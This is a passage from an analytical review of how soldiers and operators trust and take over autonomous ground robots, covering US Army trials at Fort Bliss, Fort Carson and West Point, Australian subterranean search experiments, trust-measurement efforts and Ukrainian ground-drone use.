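|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Time to pass an obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Time standing still at an obstacle | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Distance from the ideal route at obstacles | 1.21 m | 1.21 m | 2.25 m |
| Time standing still on the detour to the sign | 3.0 s | 27.3 s | 10.3 s |

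Missions took about seven minutes longer in the second mode than in teleoperation, and nearly eight minutes longer in the third. The difference between the two autonomous modes was not statistically significant. Soldiers controlled the vehicle for 53 percent of the time in the second mode, where they took over by teleoperation, and 56 percent in the third, where they used the steerable waypoint. Alban and colleagues describe this as a 45 percent reduction in the task of driving, but the reduction in minutes was proportionally smaller because the missions lasted longer. If the percentages apply to whole missions, a soldier steered for about 12.6 minutes in the second mode, compared with 16.7 in teleoperation.

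The steerable waypoint shortened the stops, as its designers had intended. But soldiers took longer to pass an obstacle with it than when they stopped and took over, and they strayed almost twice as far from the ideal route. The stops also explain little of the longer mission times, since by a rough estimate they added less than a minute in the second mode over ten obstacles and one detour. Most of the remaining six minutes probably came from the vehicle's own driving, which the soldiers found slower than theirs.

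In interviews afterwards, the soldiers rated teleoperation nine out of ten, the autonomy seven and the steerable waypoint four. All thirteen said they would use both teleoperation and the autonomy in the field. Only four said they would use the steerable waypoint, and only if it was improved and they did not have to give up control. Soldiers spoke of "fighting the bot" and complained that the vehicle kept stopping to "think". Ten of the thirteen found it easier to intervene by teleoperation.

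Soldiers liked the autonomy for long distances, such as convoys, because it would free them to look for bombs along the route. But questionnaires after each mission did not show that the autonomy made the work easier. Soldiers reported more frustration when using the steerable waypoint and thought they had performed worse with it. The other parts of the workload score did not differ significantly between modes.

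Soldiers sometimes intervened when the software was working as designed but its route didn't suit their priorities. A crew that wants to stay hidden may drive over a bush that the software would go around, because a wide detour can give away the vehicle's position. The soldiers therefore used the steerable waypoint to push the vehicle through things they thought it could cross. A simple count of interventions would not distinguish these cases from navigation failures.

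### How far Fort Bliss measured trust

The experimenters chose cones too short for the vehicle's laser to detect, although the software could detect the barrels and steer round them. In the slalom, the planned route led straight through a line of cones, so the vehicle would have hit some unless the soldier intervened. The cones were a fair test of whether soldiers could deal with a known blind spot, but they also meant that relying fully on the autonomy would have been a mistake at several points on the course.

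How often soldiers took over reflected their instructions as well as their trust, because the experimenters expected them to take over at obstacles in the second mode and cued them during the missions about which mode to use. The course was also short and full of obstacles, which favoured driving by hand, and it did not test the long, dull routes for which the soldiers wanted the autonomy. The measure of route-keeping favoured driving by hand too, since the "ideal" route was the track of an expert who had driven the course by teleoperation.

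Training lasted half a day and included practice on a simulated version of the course. Soldiers normally spend several weeks learning a new system. Alban and colleagues considered the short training a major reason for the poor results, and took the complaint about a "lack of vehicle response" as a sign that the soldiers had not understood the steerable waypoint. They may be right, but the complaint is also a fairly accurate description of the tool, because the software chose its own path after the soldier had moved the point. The experiment had no second group with longer training, which could have shown which explanation was better.

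The experimenters did not ask the soldiers to rate their trust. They inferred that a lack of trust may have contributed to the results, mainly because tank drivers learn to keep direct control of their vehicle at all times. But the autonomy was rated seven out of ten and thirteen soldiers were willing to use it, which is hard to reconcile with general distrust. The soldiers seem more likely to have distrusted one function, the steerable waypoint, which is what Lee and See call functional specificity. Steering the waypoint was slower and less accurate than taking over, so their low opinion of it was arguably well calibrated.

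Alban and colleagues suggested more training to develop trust, and recruiting people with experience of unmanned systems. People with that experience might well have produced better scores, but would have been a poorer guide to how an ordinary tank crew would treat the vehicle in its first weeks.

### How far the vehicle got without help

How often an operator needs to intervene also depends on the route-planning software. *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Two-Level Planning Technology Assessment* (Bodt, Childers and colleagues, 2010) describes an Army test in April 2009 at Fort Indiantown Gap, Pennsylvania, that compared three versions of this software on the same type of vehicle. Operators were not allowed to help. The researchers blocked each planned route with trucks, barrels and cones, so the vehicle drove into a dead end and had to find another way to its goal.

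The oldest planner looked about 40 metres ahead and otherwise kept to the original route. It reached the goal in 5 of 15 runs, or 33 percent. The second planner added the sensors' findings to the larger map and drew a new route when necessary. It succeeded in 18 of 28 runs, or 64 percent. The third combined a score for crossing the nearby ground with a score for the longer route, and succeeded in 12 of 25 runs, or 48 percent.

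The second and third planners are hard to compare because only the second had an extra program for tight manoeuvres such as three-point turns. This program helped the vehicle get out of dead ends, but it also made the vehicle reverse into brush and trees that were not on the map, and five runs ended in an emergency stop as a result.

The trials were also not independent. On one route, each run through the shrubs left a wider gap for the next, so later runs were easier whichever planner the robot used.

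Before the field runs, the researchers tried the same routes in a simulator, where the second planner reached the goal every time. Simulated runs of the same planner on the same route were almost identical, while the real ones varied widely. An operator who knew the vehicle only from the simulator would have expected far too much of it.

Bodt and colleagues conclude that the two newer planners greatly reduce the need for intervention, but the evidence is indirect because operators were not allowed to intervene. The newer planners failed to reach the goal in 23 of 53 runs. The experiment measured how far the vehicle got alone, but not how many takeovers it would have needed to finish or how long each takeover would have lasted.

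Better planning can also make the vehicle harder to supervise. On some routes, the only way out led back past the starting point. Bodt and colleagues warn that an operator who saw the vehicle heading for its goal, and later saw it driving in the opposite direction, could find this inexplicable. With the third planner, the vehicle often circled in a dead end while its map filled in. In two runs on nearly identical routes, it circled eight times. It then found the way out in one run but not in the other. An operator watching the eighth circle would have had little basis for deciding whether to wait or take over.

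Water was a clearer reason for operators to take over. The Fort Bliss soldiers had worried that the software did not treat water as an obstacle, and in an extra run at Fort Indiantown Gap the vehicle drove into water it had not detected.

### Assistance for the person driving

Software can also help while a person keeps driving. In *Experimental evaluation of assistive behaviors for man-portable robots*, Pierce, Baran and Bodt (2010) designed experiments to measure how well people operate small robots with this kind of help. They compared two levels of assistance with a teleoperation baseline. The first detected and avoided obstacles, and the second added open space planning. Adding functions in steps makes it easier to tell which one changed performance. At Fort Bliss, by contrast, the third mode differed from teleoperation in both who normally drove and how the soldier intervened.

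In a civilian experiment reported in *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System*, Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues (2011) had people steer a robot through an obstacle course with and without such assistance. With assistance, people hit fewer obstacles but took longer. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the job, since a collision is more serious near a bomb than in an empty corridor.

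Differences between the drivers in spatial ability and locus of control (how far people believe they control what happens to them) mattered more than the assistance did. This is another reason for caution about the Fort Bliss experiment, where all the participants had the same trade and the same training in direct control.

### Expert operators against robots on their own

By the early 2020s, robots could search a complex site with very little steering. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested how much an operator still added to their performance. They used robots from an Australian team that had tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge, a DARPA competition for searching tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces.

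They first analysed four one-hour runs the team had carried out in natural caves. The operator had driven a robot by hand for less than nine minutes in the four hours, mostly to send it somewhere new. This redirection led to two of the sixteen objects the team found.

For the main experiment, the researchers built three courses at a test site in Brisbane, with tunnels, ramps, rough ground and dead ends. Each course contained 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. Two operators worked on every course with three or four robots, some tracked and some legged (Spots). Each operator first did a half-hour mission in which he could intervene as he liked, then watched the robots search the same course without directing them. There were twelve missions in total, six of each kind.

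The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator and 81 without one. They also covered more ground with an operator, about 17,700 square metres compared with 15,900. Safety problems led to two emergency stops in the missions with an operator and three in those without. Robinson and colleagues express this as a 34 percent lower rate of stops, but the difference is only one stop.

In the second kind of mission, an operator still had to confirm each object the robots reported, because the detection software produced many false alarms, and safety observers followed the robots with emergency stops. The operator could not correct a report that gave the wrong object or location, as he could in his own missions. One operator said that he could have scored two more points on an autonomous run if he had been able to step in. Part of the nine-object difference may therefore come from better reports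 rather than better searching. The order of the missions probably helped the autonomous runs, because the operator had already seen the course and could recognise objects more quickly.

Operators drove by hand for an average of only two minutes and three seconds per mission, which the paper gives as 7.6 percent of mission time in one passage and 1.25 percent in another. Most of the time, they directed the robots by assigning tasks or marking areas to search first. They intervened much less heavily than the soldiers at Fort Bliss, who drove with a joystick more than half the time. But the two experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the whole change to better software. The Brisbane operators were experts, and their robots did not face a line of invisible cones as the robots at Fort Bliss did.

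### Interventions that helped and interventions that did not

In Brisbane, operators helped most clearly at a narrow gap. Robots on their own got stuck there or failed to continue past it, but an operator could get one through by setting a waypoint or briefly driving it manually. Operators also saved time by sending a robot to a promising area that it would otherwise have reached late. On the first course, one operator's team found 15 objects eleven and a half minutes sooner than the robots did alone. Local knowledge was useful too. One operator watched a Spot walk into rough grass and fall, and said he would have moved it away, though he was not sure this would have saved it.

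On the last course, the robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner by themselves than with the same kind of help from the operator. After another mission, an operator said that he had given a robot a few hints but doubted that it had needed them. In the most harmful case, during an earlier cave run outside the experiment, the operators lost confidence in the autonomy and took over, then caused robots to roll over and damaged the hardware.

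Operators can also intervene for reasons that have little to do with how the robot is performing at that moment. One Brisbane operator said he felt more need to intervene on a day when trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood. The course was also harder that day, and he could not tell which was responsible.

Less experienced operators have more difficulty judging when to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 staff and doctoral students watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had intermediate experience and five were experienced. The robot ran into trouble at a planned point in each tunnel, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, and the simulation then stopped. The researchers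 later resumed it from that point to see how much more of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

Novices intervened earlier than the others. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall, while experienced operators gave it more time to free itself. After a novice intervened, the robot did not explore significantly more ground, on average, than it did without help (in the statistical sense). Interventions by the other two groups did improve on the robot's own performance. Timing was only part of the reason. Experienced operators also pointed the robot away from the trouble, whereas others sometimes sent it back towards a narrow tunnel.

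Even with experience, participants did not always help by intervening. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made its mistake late, returning to a long passage it had already explored when a shorter, unexplored one was available. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. It is much harder for a supervisor to notice a problem when a robot is moving steadily in the wrong direction than when it has stopped.

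Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and the intermediate group only 4.2. Most of the 27 participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, but it would not have asked in the tunnel where it did not detect its mistake.

These findings warrant some caution because the experienced group had only five members and the analysis, like that of Conlon and colleagues, appears to count each person's repeated tasks as independent observations. Participants could also intervene only once, whereas a real operator who has placed a bad waypoint can place another.

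### What a takeover costs

Taking over delays the vehicle even if the soldier then drives well. At Fort Bliss, the vehicle stood still for 27 seconds on the detour to the sign when soldiers intervened by teleoperation, compared with three seconds when they had been driving all along. The soldiers asked for a way to take the controls without stopping, and thought this would help them more than an improved steerable waypoint.

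Any loss of awareness is harder to measure. About once a minute, the Fort Bliss soldiers heard a question about the mission through their headphones. Some questions were about the present, such as the vehicle's heading, some were about the recent past, and some required a prediction, such as how long the vehicle would take to reach a certain area. The mode made no significant difference to answers about the present or the past. Predictions took an average of 11.3 seconds in teleoperation, 8.8 seconds in the second mode and 12.8 seconds with the steerable waypoint. They were somewhat less accurate in both autonomous modes, but that difference could have been due to chance.

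Alban and colleagues conclude that autonomy reduces awareness, because a soldier who has not been driving must search the display to answer a question. Their results support this more clearly for the steerable waypoint than for autonomy in general, since soldiers made their quickest predictions in the second mode. Most of the questions were about the vehicle, and the study did not test whether a soldier who had stopped steering was more likely to notice a person beside the track, which is the sort of benefit the soldiers hoped for.

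Manual control can also take attention away from everything else. One of the Brisbane operators said that once he picked up the joystick, he could do nothing else. When operators could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a newly detected object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only watch. They then needed another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Their familiarity with the course in the second mission probably accounts for some of the difference, and nobody had told them to report as fast as possible. They also reported more mental demand and time pressure in the missions where they could intervene.

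A soldier on foot may have to stop walking to take over a robot. Redden, Pettitt and colleagues (2010), in *Scaling Robotic Displays*, had officer candidates at Fort Benning, Georgia, drive a PackBot either while walking or from a series of halts. They made fewer driving errors, left the course less often and detected more items when they drove from a halt. The researchers concluded that most soldiers would be unable to multitask well enough to control a robot while walking until robots could navigate more autonomously. A patrol that relies on a robot to follow waypoints therefore needs somewhere safe to halt in case someone has to take the controls.

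### Trust after watching

The two Brisbane operators said they trusted the robots more after watching them work alone. Earlier in the project, one of them said, they had often wanted to take over because they did not trust the robots. He had expected the robots to run out of time on the paths they had chosen, but they covered the ground. He concluded that he should leave the robots alone unless he had a clear reason to intervene, and he recommended that new operators begin by watching autonomous runs.

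This account of growing trust is more direct than the inference at Fort Bliss, but it comes from interviews with two people, not repeated measurements. Both had already completed about 100 missions, and at least one had helped set up the experiment. Their trust had limits. One still considered the system's reliability inadequate, and both sometimes found the robots' choices hard to understand, even when the results were good.

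The Brisbane operators could not intervene, so they had to wait and see whether a hesitating robot would recover. This was a fairly safe way to learn, because other people were responsible for stopping the robots if something went wrong. One operator said that he therefore did not worry much about safety, and that he might have been more stressed watching the robots by himself.

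## Military exercises with robots

In a military exercise, a platoon has its own mission and can usually complete it without the robot, so soldiers can leave the robot behind. The operators at Fort Bliss and in Brisbane could not. Exercises also involve commanders, fatigue, rough terrain and an opposing force. But researchers lose much of their control over events, and some of these exercises have produced more anecdotes than measurements.

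### Cadets and a robot dog at West Point

During summer training at the US Military Academy at West Point, researchers gave cadet platoons a Spot robot to take on raids and attacks. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe the exercises in an article for the academy's Modern War Institute but don't give the year. Of the 357 cadets, 97 percent were aged 19 to 21 and 73 percent were men. About three in four had never used a robot in military training. Most agreed they could complete a task with one, but they tended to see robots as tools rather than teammates.

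Researchers introduced platoons of cadets to the robot Spot at a helicopter landing zone. They had a couple of minutes to explain its features and gave little guidance, because they wanted to see whether the cadets would use it at all. Cadets could give it orders in ordinary speech, such as to crouch behind a tree or show them the far side of a Humvee.

A researcher steered Spot by remote control and made it respond to these orders as an autonomous robot might, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Spot can follow waypoints, but the researchers wanted consistent behaviour in an exercise that the academy was grading. Like the Bristol experiment, the study therefore measured responses to apparent autonomy. Whether they knew it or not, cadets who sent Spot ahead were relying on a person's hearing, understanding and steering. If they later expected the same abilities from a Spot that was following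 waypoints, they would trust it too much.

The raid was a quick assault on a group of buildings. Cadets greeted Spot with eye rolls, and a platoon leader asked sarcastically what it could do. Some platoons abandoned it, and others brought it along only as a backup. Many tried it, but most cadets did not trust it enough to use it until near the end. They then sent it to look at the objective while they waited at a safe distance, and later had it lead the way and climb stairs to check rooms. One cadet said Spot had passed through an area with a trip mine and so prevented a casualty. Walking into the mine was useful to the platoon, but it does not show that Spot could recognise one.

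These cadets were well placed to judge the robot. They could watch from safety as it scouted and quickly see whether it had found anything, and they lost little if it had not. Scouting also suited the robot, which had an all-round camera and could climb stairs.

In the attack, other cadets had to push a long way through thick undergrowth towards an enemy vehicle. Some were enthusiastic at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator. But Spot was loud enough to give away their approach, slower than cadets on foot, and hesitant on rough ground, "almost like a skittish dog". After a few bad experiences, the cadets abandoned it.

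Segars and Rovira conclude that trust was hard to build in the raid and hard to maintain in the attack. A simpler explanation for the attack is that Spot was noisy and could not keep up with a platoon trying to approach unheard, so leaving it behind arguably reflected well-calibrated trust. The cadets would have been wrong only if they had concluded that Spot was useless for raids as well. Some of the hesitant movement may also have come from the researcher's steering rather than the robot's legs, and the article does not separate the two.

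The article does not report how many platoons used or abandoned Spot, and it gives no trust scores for either mission. There were also far fewer separate decisions than cadets. If each platoon had 30 to 40 of the 357 cadets, there were only about nine to twelve platoons, and one sceptical leader could have decided for a whole platoon. The contrast between the raid and the attack is plausible, but these figures are not enough to measure it.

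A conference paper, *The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), examined team members' trust in the person controlling Spot. The paper is part of a larger study of a four-legged robot in military training, apparently the same project. Those who trusted the operator more also tended to trust the robot more, rely on it more and want to use it again. The paper suggests that improving trust in operators may increase confidence in robots.

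The result is a correlation, so the influence may run the other way, with people crediting the operator because they liked what the robot did. If the participants included the West Point cadets, some of them must have known that a person was controlling Spot, which would weaken the study's claim to measure responses to an autonomous teammate. Confidence in an operator is also a poor reason to trust a robot to return to base on its own, because the operator can no longer help when the link fails. A platoon that has trusted the operator's skill may know very little about what the robot will do alone.

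### Armed robots at Fort Carson

From June to August 2020, US Army soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested robotic combat vehicles, uncrewed armoured vehicles meant to scout ahead of crewed ones and fire if necessary. The four robots were converted M113s, an old type of tracked troop carrier. Each needed a driver and a gunner, who sat in one of two modified Bradley fighting vehicles. According to Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles*, the soldiers had two weeks of training and a week of live fire, then spent two weeks manoeuvring through mountains, desert and a mock town. Software helped to find targets and aim the gun, but the Army said that people would still decide whether to fire.

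*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers twelve of the soldiers. Eight drove the robots or fired their guns, and four operated the modified Bradleys. Evaluators scored the four robot crews by the Army's standard for crewed vehicles, which requires at least 70 points out of 100 to qualify in an engagement. The paper lists seven engagements per crew, and the crews qualified in 23 of the 28. Two crews qualified in all seven, and a third qualified in six. The least experienced crew qualified in three because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

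These scores measure gunnery far more than navigation. Six of the seven engagements were defensive, and a vehicle on the defensive normally fires from a halt. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's modernisation of armoured vehicles, said the target-recognition software worked well when the robot was stationary, but that when the robot was moving, the gun and sights bounced too much for the software to get a clear picture.

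Despite the good scores, the crews gave the technology low to moderate ratings:

| Average rating | Robot drivers | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's intelligence (1–7) | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Vehicle's safety (1–7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Vehicle's trustworthiness (1–7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Vehicle's autonomous capability (1–7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Trust in cameras and other awareness systems (0–100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
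| Questionnaire on the live-fire exercise (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.34 |

The vehicle's average ratings were all below the neutral score of 4, and the drivers, who had direct experience of its autonomous driving, rated it lowest. These averages come from very few answers. The drivers' scores appear to come from seven ratings and the gunners' from six. The spread of the drivers' scores for autonomous capability is consistent with six ratings of 1 and one of 4. Since only eight soldiers operated the robots, some probably answered more than once or in both roles.

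Soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. Brewer and colleagues suggest this was partly because the system was new to the soldiers and still early in development. In reviews after each exercise, soldiers were cautious about the equipment and unsure how reliable it was. It sometimes failed, possibly without showing them why, and faulty displays made it harder to follow what was happening.

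The vehicle's speed was also limited in autonomous mode for safety, so a driver who needed to keep up with the platoon had a reason to take the controls even if he trusted the software to steer.

The gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous driving poorly although they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues think the drivers may have influenced them. The TIP model describes this kind of spread through a team. But the gunners may also have formed their own opinion by watching the robot's progress.

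Brewer and colleagues also counted the words that crews used during four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 6 to 8 percent of the speech in most runs and about 4 percent in the lowest-scoring one, compared with about 2.7 percent in ordinary language. They hope that such counts might improve measures of trust. But there were only four runs, and the pattern could simply mean that crews who saw more targets talked more about them.

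Officials presented the experiment more favourably while it was under way. Coffman told reporters that soldiers had said they needed about 30 minutes to learn to operate the robots. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reports that he called the experiment 100 percent successful because officials had learned from it, a standard almost any experiment would meet. His remark about training does not necessarily conflict with the ratings, because a soldier can learn the controls in half an hour and still find reasons over the following weeks not to use the autonomy.

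Earlier results with cadets had sounded more positive. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes cadets driving an armed robot and firing its gun in a simulator. Brewer, who sat with them as vehicle commander, said they picked up the basics with minimal training. The cadets worked beside a researcher who knew the system, and they did not have to deal with a real vehicle's faults, as the Fort Carson soldiers did.

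### The puddle problem

At Fort Carson, the robots managed only what Major Corey Wallace called "very limited waypoint navigation". They were fairly good at detecting and steering around rocks, tree stumps and fallen logs, but puddles were much harder. Wallace said a robot could not detect how deep a puddle was. Jeffrey Langhout, director of the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, confirmed that the Army had no sensor that could.

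Deciding whether to cross water is partly a problem of measuring its depth, as it was when an Army vehicle drove into water at Fort Indiantown Gap. But even with a perfect depth sensor, the decision would still depend on how deep the vehicle can wade, how firm the bottom is, how long the detour would take and what happens if the vehicle gets stuck.

Suppose a detour around a puddle takes four minutes and recovering a stuck vehicle takes two hours. If only time matters, crossing the puddle makes sense when the chance of getting stuck is below 4 in 120, or about 3 percent. A commander might accept a much higher risk if the detour were in view of the enemy, or insist on a much lower one if the recovery crew would come under fire. Even route-planning software that steers well cannot make these distinctions if it treats all puddles alike.

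People judge the risk from context, such as fresh tyre tracks leading out of the far side or reeds growing at the edge. When the robots could not make sense of something, an operator had to look through their sensors and decide. But the operator was missing information too. Sergeant Matthew Morris, who drove one of the robots, got no sound from it and wanted to be able to see downwards on slopes. He also could not feel soft sand or a dangerous tilt, as a driver in a Humvee can. Wallace asked whether a microphone and an artificial horizon, which displays tilt, might make up for this.

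A robot that stops at every puddle irritates its operator, who may get into the habit of sending it through. If the software misclassifies deep water as flat ground, the robot won't stop.

Accounts of the robots' skill at Fort Carson differ. Langhout said their sensors kept them out of ditches on the way to a waypoint, while Breaking Defense lists ditches among the obstacles that still confused them. Coffman cited a robot in Europe that had carried supplies three kilometres to a command post without human help earlier that year. This showed that such a delivery was possible, but not how often one would succeed.

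### What became of the robotic combat vehicle

The Army ran a second experiment at Fort Hood, Texas, in the summer of 2022. Inside Defense had reported plans for a company-sized exercise with 18 vehicles, larger than the platoon-sized one at Fort Carson. The U.S. Army's *1–7 Cav Support Army Senior Leaders With Robotic Vehicles’ Decision Making* (2022) calls the experiment the largest ground robotic experiment in the Army's history and describes intense heat and dust. The Army wanted data and soldiers' opinions to help it decide what to buy.

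Later exercises showed that the robots needed more people than planned. At Fort Carson, Coffman had said that the Army wanted one person to control twelve robots by 2035. In a later July exercise, probably in 2023, a platoon used two control vehicles for four robots, the same ratio as at Fort Carson. The U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* reports that the platoon needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively and communicate on different radio networks. That September, a cavalry troop used three vehicles for four robots at the National Training Center. These exercises show that a robot can add work that better steering would not remove, because someone still has to report what the robot sees and coordinate it with everyone else. They do not show that soldiers trusted the robots less.

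Off-road driving software also fell short of expectations. After a test in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). In May 2025 the Army halted the programme because it did not want to commit to a single supplier and pay almost $3 million per vehicle. Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* reports that two senior defence officials confirmed the cancellation. The Congressional Research Service instead describes the decision as a move in a different and cheaper direction. The stated reasons were cost and competition, so the decision is not evidence that soldiers had rejected the robots.

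The Army's chief technology officer confirmed in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025) that the Army had also abandoned the driving software it had developed for its robots. By then it was looking for commercial vehicles. *2nd Cavalry tests ground robots for xTech contest*, also in Breaking Defense, gives a target price below $650,000. Breaking Defense also quotes Lieutenant General Robert Rasch asking how the Army could avoid needing four operators for one robot.

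Trials with soldiers have continued under this new approach. In August 2025, the Army gave three companies contracts to add self-driving systems to light infantry vehicles, with soldiers due to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026 (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). The Army later let the companies use any vehicle. In March 2026, soldiers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany used several vendors' ground robots for infantry tasks on rugged terrain (Saldivar, 2026, *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge*). A video by Stewart and Winston (2026) shows a self-driving light vehicle at Fort Hood that April. The low ratings from Fort Carson apply to converted troop carriers and early software, so they may not reflect how soldiers would rate the newer vehicles.

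### The Army's attempt to measure trust

In 2023, the Pentagon created the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, including in how people interact with them. The Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory in New Jersey took on the work concerning weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how the laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

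| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled and took apart drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Operated systems for three weeks, by day and night, with simulated munitions |
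| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The researchers built the virtual environment from the tabletop exercise's terrain and scenarios, and added errors that people and machines had made in the tabletop and force-on-force exercises. Laboratory simulations rarely include mistakes taken from real use. In the virtual environment, the researchers could also measure how much soldiers relied on the equipment and examine how trust varied with its level of autonomy.

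The force-on-force exercise had the best design for following trust over time. Eleven soldiers from one platoon filled in questionnaires before and after training with an armed drone, then after platoon missions and after company missions. Comparing their answers could separate first impressions from the effects of experience, which the West Point study could not do. Researchers also lived alongside the soldiers for a month and recorded them with cameras and with recorders on the soldiers' uniforms. The recordings may capture doubts that a questionnaire would miss, although soldiers may behave differently when they know they are being filmed.

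At the live-fire event, researchers planned to have three groups use drones of differing reliability, so they could compare how reliability affected trust with real equipment. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. The soldiers never got to fire it at the planned static targets.

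Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point on trust, but do not report how the soldiers' ratings changed. Such ratings would need careful interpretation, because a soldier whose drone breaks learns that it is fragile but may learn little about whether it follows its route accurately or drops its load in the right place. The breakdown also forced soldiers to stop using the drones, whether or not they still trusted them.

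The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire, with help from subject experts at West Point, because existing ones had mostly been tested on civilians or inexperienced military personnel. Soldiers compared AI with a human "battle buddy" in tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. The questionnaire combined five-point scales, true-or-false questions and short comments.

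To check what the questionnaire measured, the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that sorts questions into groups, called factors, whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Questions that all measure trust should form sensible groups. The first group concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions were positive about trust but correlated negatively with the factor.

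Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or "double-barreled", meaning they asked about two things at once. A soldier who finds a drone accurate but fragile, for instance, cannot clearly answer whether it is "accurate and robust". The three events in the analysis also had only 67 participants, which is few for this method, so the groups might change with more data. The researchers planned to address these weaknesses in the next version.

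Only limited results have been published since then. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a March 2025 briefing, presented only the first two groups of questions. It also summarised survey answers on autonomous weapons, in which soldiers most often asked for equipment that was simple, reliable and did not slow down the unit. They were sceptical of voice commands because battlefields are chaotic. At West Point, by contrast, a human listener had interpreted the cadets' orders.

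Barth (2026), in *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system*, gives no trust scores from the programme but describes a newer experiment in which soldiers used a simulator to try eight controllers for remotely driven vehicles. Some preferred one type but performed better with another. Cheng, one of the laboratory's psychologists, concluded that researchers need to measure performance as well as ask soldiers what they like. Trust ratings also need comparison with performance, because a high rating may reflect a comfortable controller rather than the robot's ability to reach its waypoint.

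### Why trust grew, stalled or collapsed

In the West Point raid, cadets' trust grew after they found a job the robot could do while they waited in safety. At Fort Carson, the autonomy was slow and faulty, so soldiers had good reason to drive by hand, but doing so gave them fewer chances to see the autonomy succeed. Their trust could therefore have stayed low even if the software had improved during the exercise. In the West Point attack, Spot first failed before it had a record of success, which is when the Beta model predicts that trust falls furthest.

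Pace mattered in several of these cases. Spot could not keep up with cadets on foot, the Fort Carson vehicles were slower in autonomous mode, and the tank crewmen at Fort Bliss had complained of a vehicle that kept stopping to "think". A robot that reaches every waypoint can still be a burden if the platoon has to wait for it. But no exercise changed the robot's speed while keeping everything else the same, so pace remains a likely but untested explanation. An exercise could test it fairly easily by letting some crews drive faster in autonomous mode than others.

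The exercises cannot establish how quickly trust normally grows or disappears. The West Point evidence is mostly quotations, the Fort Carson ratings do not follow individual soldiers through the experiment, and the trust programme has not published the changes it recorded in its platoon. None of the published accounts reports how soldiers reacted when a robot lost its link and came back by itself, so a unit considering retro-traverse still has to rely on laboratory results and its own trials.

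Like laboratory experiments, exercises leave out most of the danger. Barth reports that the laboratory's staff find it hard to give simulated events realistic consequences while keeping them safe and repeatable. In a graded exercise, a platoon leader may also reject an unfamiliar robot because experimenting with it could lower his grade.

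## Robots and drones in service

Soldiers in Ukraine use ground robots under real danger, which exercises leave out, and far more often than any exercise could. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026, or roughly one every three and a half minutes. That rate is consistent with a count that began in January, so the total appears to cover less than eight months.

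Ukraine's use of ground drones was still growing. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* cites Defence Ministry figures of 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October.

Most of these missions carry supplies or casualties. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95 percent of tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. Russian drones keep lorries away from the forward positions, so soldiers transfer loads to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry them on foot. Robots can replace people on this last and most exposed stretch. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and ten times as much in January 2026.

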